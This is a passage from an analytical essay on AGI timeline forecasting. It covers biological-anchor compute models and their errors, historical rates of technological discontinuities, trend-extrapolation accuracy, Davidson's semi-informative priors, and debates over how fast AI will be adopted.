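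Davidson's model also allowed for bottlenecks, since extra researchers can't make a training run finish sooner or build a chip factory quickly. Even so, he expected AI to take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander reports the results. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's estimates gave 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and prices were quite close, although neither model accounted for companies training their AI systems for longer. Most of the error came from algorithms, which had improved 3-fold a year instead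 of the assumed 1.3-fold.

In 2020, GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP was twelve orders of magnitude below a requirement of about 10^35. The table shows how long the gap takes to close at different constant rates. The 2.8 in the first and third rows is the growth in computation implied by Crox's totals.

| Inputs | Growth in computation | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
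| Assumed in the forecasts | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Correcting computation only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Correcting algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Correcting both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the original rate gives 2042 and the corrected rate gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because growth slows in her model. The rates she assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the same gap takes 30 years to close. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

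Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an estimate based on six networks and one task.

She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because large groups of researchers compete directly to improve on a benchmark like this one, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She said she had done very little research on the subject and expected many readers to change her assumption.

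Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment went the wrong way. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, the 22 years in the table would have become 18. The remaining error came from the study itself, which measured progress on matching AlexNet, an easy task by 2019. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't already found the easy improvements. The narrow benchmark therefore made progress look too slow, rather than too fast as Cotra had worried.

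Alexander is somewhat encouraged that correcting one input gives a forecast that would have looked remarkably good six years later. This is a fair point about the model's structure, but anyone using the model in 2020 had to choose that input without the later data. Cotra also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

### Computers or algorithms?

Later evidence suggests that algorithms may have improved even faster than Crox's comparison implied. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplied by Epoch's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, this means effective compute grows nearly 22-fold a year. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take nine years.

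The figures for computation are uncertain too. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation a company used to train its models, and their estimates can be wrong in the same direction for years. For example, growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP would reach about 2 × 10^26 by 2026. If the leading models used only half as much, that projection would be twice the actual figure.

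An overestimate of this kind partly cancels out in a forecast of effective compute. If a model reached a given level with less computation than outsiders thought, its algorithms must have been more efficient than they thought, so the estimate of effective compute stays about the same. Alexander credits the improvement in AI since 2020 mainly to the construction of giant data centres, and an error of this kind would mean that algorithms deserve more of the credit.

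The error matters more to a forecaster who extends training computation alone, because that series leaves out gains in efficiency. Future algorithmic progress is also much harder to estimate than future computation, because it depends on research, whereas a forecaster can use construction plans to follow the money, chips and electricity that computation requires. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in computation.

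The estimates of algorithmic progress also give a rough idea of where AI now stands among Cotra's anchors. Suppose a developer trained a 2026 model with 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, matching that model with 2020 algorithms would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. If they have improved sixfold a year, it would take about 5 × 10^30. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor and below the others. At either rate, algorithms have already improved by more than the hundredfold that Cotra allowed for the short-horizon anchor over the whole century.

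| Anchor | Years from 2026 at 10.7-fold growth | Years from 2026 at 22-fold growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short horizon | 3 | 1 |
| Medium horizon | 5 | 3 |
| Long horizon | 8 | 5 |
| Evolution | 12 | 8 |

Horizon length, which Cotra considered one of her largest uncertainties, now separates the first three rows by only a few years. In 2021 she told Filan that she would give the short-horizon anchor much more weight if a model learned a puzzle game like Baba Is You with less compute than an hour-long horizon implied. A good player may need an hour to solve a level of such a game and gets no score along the way.

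Something similar seems to have happened with language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word. In early 2026, Alexander noted that METR's time horizon for the best models was approaching a day, and it has since passed one. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor is too low, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Models that learn largely from immediate feedback and can still do a day's work are therefore evidence for her short horizon, though not conclusive evidence, because companies now also train models on longer tasks and no model has yet transformed the economy.

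In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that by 2100 developers could afford a training run on the scale of evolution. The table puts such a run in the 2030s, but only if growth of 10-fold or more a year continues for another eight to twelve years.

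## How often do technological trends break?

Any date projected from effective compute depends on its growth continuing. Other technologies provide some evidence about how long such trends last. Some trends fail through a *discontinuity*, a jump in which many years of progress at the old rate arrive at once, and others through a *trend break*, a lasting change in the rate.

### Looking for jumps

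The research group AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI was likely to leap ahead suddenly, so it looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to particle accelerators.

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then had to choose what to measure. A new cotton gin, for instance, might change how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, what the cleaning cost, or how many workers got hurt. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out measures that someone could invent just to produce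 a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street.

They converted each new record into years of progress:

size of jump = (progress since last record / past progress per year) − years since last record

Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 units adds 200, which is 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump.

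The past rate of breaks depends partly on judgment. The researchers assumed linear or exponential progress unless the data clearly had another shape, and they decided for each record when the current trend had begun. They called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years ahead of the trend, and *robust* if it clearly departed from an established trend. When data are sparse or erratic, a new record can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

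| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes all 14 large, robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the long-range Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor from 1987.

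Some of these jumps came from smooth progress crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aeroplanes didn't have the range to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Someone could have seen this jump coming by following the speed and range of aeroplanes instead of only the record for crossings.

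Nuclear weapons caused a much larger jump. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, or over three thousand if one assumes a linear trend or leaves out the early figure for gunpowder.

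By contrast, the evidence on explosive power per dollar is thin but shows no clear improvement. In 2014 prices, producing one more nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The bomb figure leaves out most of the development cost, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

Chess programs improved without a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's Elo rating, a score calculated from its results against opponents, from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from the trend that it singles out, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the previous rate.

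### One record, several rates

AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because its researchers looked for jumps. Trends picked without regard to jumps should have fewer. But the frequencies could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per trend, per data point or per year. About 32% of trends had a large, robust jump at some point, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Averaged across trends, the rate was 0.1% a year. Pooling the years of all the trends instead gives only about 0.02% a year, but thousands of early years with poor data strongly influence that figure.

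Suppose a series of AI scores has 15 new records in six years. If large, robust jumps occur at a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in that period is 0.6%. If they occur at a rate of 1.4% per record, the chance is 19%. Neither rate is obviously right for AI, because the yearly rate is probably too low for a field where records fall every few months, and the rate per record varies with how often people publish results.

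Jumps often came with trend breaks. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, forecasters should expect progress to be faster after a jump than before it.

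### How ship size loses its jumps

A jump is a departure from an expected curve, so choosing a different curve can remove it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest battleships between 1637 and 1876. If the past trend is treated as linear and then exponential, there are 11 jumps of at least ten years' expected progress in the ships' tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and six in their weight. The biggest jump, 77 years, came in 1860 with HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls.

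The tonnage also fits a hyperbola. One divided by the cube of tonnage falls along a fairly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, which implies infinitely large ships by that date. The curve belongs to the same family as Roodman's, with *B* = 3 instead of 0.55. Against this curve, neither tonnage nor weight has a jump of more than ten years, and the jump for *Warrior* shrinks from 77 years to nine.

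The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship of 1858, had about six times the tonnage of the Navy's 1852 record holder. If we use the Navy's ships to represent the largest ships generally, it was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. A jump ahead of a hyperbolic trend can't be longer than the time left before the curve reaches infinity. This curve reaches infinity in 1869, so 11 years was the maximum.

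The hyperbola therefore removes the jumps partly by predicting something impossible. AI Impacts had no explanation for why ships would follow it, and ships must have stopped following it soon afterwards. The *Great Eastern* also lost a lot of money, and more than forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship. But a shipbuilder in 1857 with only the tonnage data would have had good reason to consider both curves, and could not have known whether a ship the size of the *Great Eastern* was four centuries early or one decade early.

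### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid choosing technologies for their jumps by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list, including aviation, candle making and condoms. His *Added techprior database* (2020) records whether he thought each technology's history contained a jump, based mostly on its Wikipedia article. He judged that 19 had a plausible jump, 13 possibly had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24% of the sample.

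Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps. That would be 8% of the sample, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about 10% of the sample would pass, which is close to Sempere's guess, though seven cases is very few.

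The same researcher objected that an entry such as "robotics" covers many technologies, so a jump somewhere in robotics is weak evidence of how likely a jump is in any single trend. Sempere compared broad entries with narrow ones and found big jumps in 24% of each. He also admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

Other critics questioned particular cases. Sempere rated the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and Nordhaus's data show the cost of computation falling at almost the same rate before and after they appeared in 1959. Some of Sempere's other cases, such as powered flight, started from zero. AI Impacts treats these separately because its measure counts the first example of anything, even a Xootr scooter, as infinitely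 many years of progress in the number of those things.

His rate per year depends on the start date he uses for each technology. Among technologies with a big jump, the average wait from first mention to jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year. For AI, he adjusted these figures by feel to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that has one.

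One critic accepted 24% as a reasonable probability of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the probability of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level at well under 5%. A jump at a particular point on a curve is much less likely than a jump somewhere along it. The critic also expected fewer surprises in a field where so many people were already looking for improvements.

### Extending ordinary trends

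Most forecasters who extend a trend aren't predicting a jump. They want to know how far off they will be if they assume that the past rate continues. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six rules, of which two matter most here:

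- Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year: cost = B · e^(−mt).
- Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane costs, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles: cost = B · x^(−w), where *x* is everything made so far.

For each year in the data, they fitted the rules to earlier years only and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called *hindcasting*. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *w* · *g*.

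Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about three after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so in these data accuracy depended more on the technology being forecast than on the rule used. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws nearly always miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them wouldn't help much.

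Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error should grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that average *τ* years from the latest value. The squared error is then proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from unpredictable future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend and shrinks as the window gets longer. The table gives the square root, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

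| Years ahead | Window of 5 yearly changes | Window of 16 yearly changes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because the effects of a good or bad year tend to carry into the next. After allowing for this, the formula fit well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. The longest window of past data they tested in detail, 16 years, gave the best forecasts. Several of the series contained trend breaks, and the errors include their effects, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

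These results cover only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies in their database whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They made that selection using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so their results probably overstate how well trends hold. The AI Impacts study probably overstates how often trends fail, because it selected trends that were likely to jump.

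### What these rates mean for AI

The extrapolation studies give a rough margin of error for AI forecasts. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so their forecasts were not much more accurate when measured in years of progress. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes has a typical error of about two years of progress for transistors and about four for DNA sequencing. Kwa and colleagues, with about six years of data, gave a three-year range for when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month. Even the transistor error, about two years either way, would give a wider range of about four years.

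This margin is valid only if an AI score behaves like the cost of a product, which nobody has shown. The same process must also continue. Nagy and colleagues could not test what happens when production stops growing exponentially, because their database had no such cases. They also noted that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

The rates for jumps are harder to apply, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. The *Great Eastern*'s sixfold increase equaled more than four centuries of progress because ships had been growing so slowly. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so a sixfold increase takes about nine months, and a ten-year jump would be a factor of about 20 billion. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess or image recognition, but that isn't very reassuring, because a jump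 too small for its list could still give one AI developer a very large lead.

How often trends jumped also depended on what they measured. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in product features that are desirable but not the main reason for making the product, such as a building's height. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had only two jumps, neither large. This fits the idea that jumps are rarer where many people work directly on what is being measured. It suggests that AI is more likely to jump in some narrow skill than in general usefulness, though six trends are weak evidence.

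Grace points out that people who use nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI are often thinking of a nuclear pile, which goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive as more fuel is added. But AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so its seven-thousand-year figure is not evidence that AI would improve itself in a chain reaction.

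Smooth progress can also surprise people. One commenter on Sempere's study argued that with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, almost anything looks continuous, including the spread of the coronavirus. Case numbers followed a smooth curve, but many governments reacted too late.

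## What follows if AI is classed with past inventions?

The trends described so far all depend on a quantity that somebody has measured for years. A forecaster doesn't need one if they treat AGI as an invention that people are trying to make and ask how long such attempts usually take. The data are then just the years in which researchers tried to build AGI and failed.

### Sixty-four failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. If people have tried something *n* times and always failed, the chance that the next attempt works is

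1 / (n + 2)

Without the imaginary success, the chance would be zero for anything that has never happened, and nobody could forecast a new invention.

Most accounts date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, for the next year. For the 16 years to 2036, the chance of failing every time is

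65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), made this calculation and then rejected it. Anyone applying Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. He compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about one more. That guess does not use evidence about how long other buildings last, just as Laplace's rule does not use evidence about how long other ambitious inventions took.

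### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the counting method but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves open:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds, judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* is the number of imaginary successes in the starting record. The fewer there are, the faster each failure lowers the estimate.
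- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial says what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

He called the result a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and this one contains a little information, taken from reference classes. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial works after *n* failures is

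1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chance of succeeding at some point in the next *m* trials simplifies to

m / (N + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years from 2020, this gives:

| First-trial probability | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 16/129 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |

The first-trial probability matters most. Someone who starts at 1/1000 gets 1.5% with the 64 failures and 1.6% without them, so their scepticism comes almost entirely from what they believed in 1956. The common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have been trying for ages is therefore weak here. The failures lower optimists' forecasts much more, because optimists would otherwise have expected AGI already.

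The number of virtual successes matters less, within a reasonable range. Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. The estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found 1/150 the most sensible of these results and mostly used one virtual success.

The start date affects the forecast much less when years are weighted by technological progress. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC instead of 1956. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, that cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age did less to bring AGI closer than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and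 the chance was 5%.

### Which inventions does AGI resemble?

To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes. The last column applies the formula above to each.

| Reference class | Basis | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
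| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expected fewer than one in the next decade | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | below 9%, or 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history, adjusted for faster recent progress | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they stay open | about 1/170 | 6% |

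He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and described all four arguments as fairly weak.

The conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He thought the first class the most relevant, but it starts from a list of successes, which makes it easy to overlook scientific fields that never reached their goals. His cautious estimate tries to correct for this. The third class has two members at most. This is the reference class problem again, and collecting more cases can't solve it here because history contains hardly any inventions on the scale of AGI.

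Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Putting AGI among the ancient ambitions would produce a far lower number from the same formula. Davidson doesn't do this because a well-funded field is working on AGI and most experts think it is possible in principle, neither of which is true of teleportation.

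### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at an ordinary pace would get the same forecast as before. He took the ordinary pace to be 4.3% a year, the rate at which American research grew between 1930 and 2014.

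The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 years and the next 16 count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%. The extra future trials raise the forecast by more than the extra past failures lower it.

He did the same with computation, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to train an AI system. To convert this into research effort, he used the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Cotra relied on. That gain is about five and a half doublings over seven years, during which total research effort roughly doubled once. If five doublings of computation equal one doubling of research, each doubling of computation counts as a little over three years in an ordinary field. All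 the rows below use a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Trials counted in | Equivalent ordinary years, 1956–2020 | Equivalent ordinary years, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researchers | 160 | 40 | 8% |
| Computation, if the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, if it costs $100 billion by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

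Davidson raised his central figure for computation to 15% by averaging in some methods based on Cotra's biological anchors. In two of them, failures start to count only once a training run uses as much computation as a brain does in two weeks, about 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 had passed that level only recently, so there were few failures to count.

His forecasts for computation turned out low. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, so the $100 billion case implies that the computation used in the largest training run grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. If that pace continued, the run he assumed for 2036 would take place in about 2031. When the method's trials are anything other than years, its forecasts therefore depend on extending a trend, which the method was meant to avoid.

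To combine everything, he gave each version a starting weight and reduced the weight of those that had most expected AGI by 2020. These are his published results:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
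| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Adjusting the weights can have the odd effect that a more pessimistic starting estimate leads to a higher forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. By 2020 they should be over 90% sure that it is impossible, because success by then was very likely under Laplace's rule, and their chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2%. If they had started with a 1/100 chance of success in the first year, the failures would have surprised them less, and their chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 6%.

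### Is a year of research really a trial?

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, doubted that a "first trial" of AGI has a clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. On this view, the prior is not even semi-informative. Research does build on earlier work, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957 by luck.

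Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that his results don't depend heavily on it. He built a version in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs, each of unknown difficulty. This makes success in the first few years almost impossible, as it should. He held the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, which is what a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. He also argues that a forecaster can drop the trials and choose a probability curve for the total effort AGI will take. He expects any reasonable curve that reflects the same judgments to change the answer by less than a factor of two.

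This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many breakthroughs remain. If three unrelated breakthroughs were missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule applied to each, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20%. Knowing what AI can't yet do could therefore change the forecast 25-fold, but the method is designed to exclude that knowledge.

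The calculation also leaves out progress in AI. Seventy years have passed since Dartmouth, so with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. In 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2%. It has fallen mainly because fewer years remain, but nothing AI learned to do in those six years could have raised it. Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence.

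Commenting on Davidson's 2021 summary of the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Sempere asked whether the low first-trial probability counts the same evidence twice. People may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of research have failed to produce it, and the method then lowers the probability again for those same 65 years. Davidson replied that a machine able to do nearly all human work would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, but conceded that hindsight might have made his range too low.

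### Electricity and the pace of change

Forecasters can also use past inventions to estimate how long a technology takes to change the economy once it exists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University class AI with electricity and the internet as a *general-purpose technology*, one that is useful in almost every part of the economy. On this basis, they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Calling AI normal does not imply that it is minor or, as they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that it is predictable.

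Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a better model need not bring faster economic change. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cited early figures in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are out of date, but they show how a technology can spread to many people long before they use it for much of their work.

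Electricity is the standard example. According to an article on the History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and put some machines close to it, whether or not that suited the flow of work. Replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which American manufacturers did on a large scale only in the 1920s.

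Factories faced obstacles to electrification besides habit. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds that electricity made them considerably more productive. Many owners still went without it, and the study points to problems with finance and infrastructure. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* draws a parallel with computers, which seemed to be everywhere in the 1980s while productivity hardly grew.

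The date this comparison predicts again depends on when we start counting. Electricity took about forty years to get from the first generating stations to the gains of the 1920s. The same delay would put AI's large gains in 2052 if counted from AlexNet in 2012, in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and in 1996 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. The comparison is better evidence for a delay of decades than for large gains in any particular decade.

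### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory around itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, theahura (2026) argues that nobody has given a good reason why AI could never do some particular human task, including managing other AIs. If so, AI could do much of the work needed for its own adoption, such as rewriting old software and reorganising an office. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a related doubt about the reference class. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced that too.

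How much AI would shorten the delay depends on what causes the delay. AI can probably speed up planning and programming a great deal. It can do much less to speed up a regulator's approval or a clinical trial in which doctors must wait two years to see whether patients relapse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) refine the earlier position in this direction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will simply overcome these human and organisational limits. They also think that people who point to an obstacle such as clinical trials tend to stop there, when they should also ask whether trials could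 be made faster. A forecaster who takes this advice has to estimate the delay separately for medicine, law, manufacturing and other fields, rather than copy electricity's forty years.

Their evidence that AI can't yet remove the obstacles to its own adoption is that it does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. This evidence is relevant because reorganising a company is also an open-ended task, but it describes the models of 2026 and gives little idea of how long the weakness will last.

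Slow adoption might also slow the technology itself. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, asks whether AGI can be developed in isolation from the real world. If it can't, Davidson's forecast of when AGI will arrive must also account for slow adoption. theahura thinks developers could easily get around slow adoption by paying people to record themselves doing a job and training the next model on the recordings. That seems more plausible for office work, where a computer can capture most of what happens, than for jobs whose results take years to appear.

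### The record of failed predictions

Earlier predictions about AI form another reference class. The Dartmouth organisers proposed that ten men could make a "significant advance" in a single summer on at least one of several problems, such as language and abstraction. Sempere cited this in reply to Davidson as a sign that the 50% chance of AGI that Laplace's rule gives for the first year might not have seemed absurd at the time. But the proposed advance was far short of AGI.

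In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

This is good evidence against trusting a confident date just because an expert gave it. If people say "about twenty years" in 1960 and again in 2010, a listener can learn very little from the phrase about when AI will come. It is sensible to give such predictions little weight, but that doesn't imply AI is far away.

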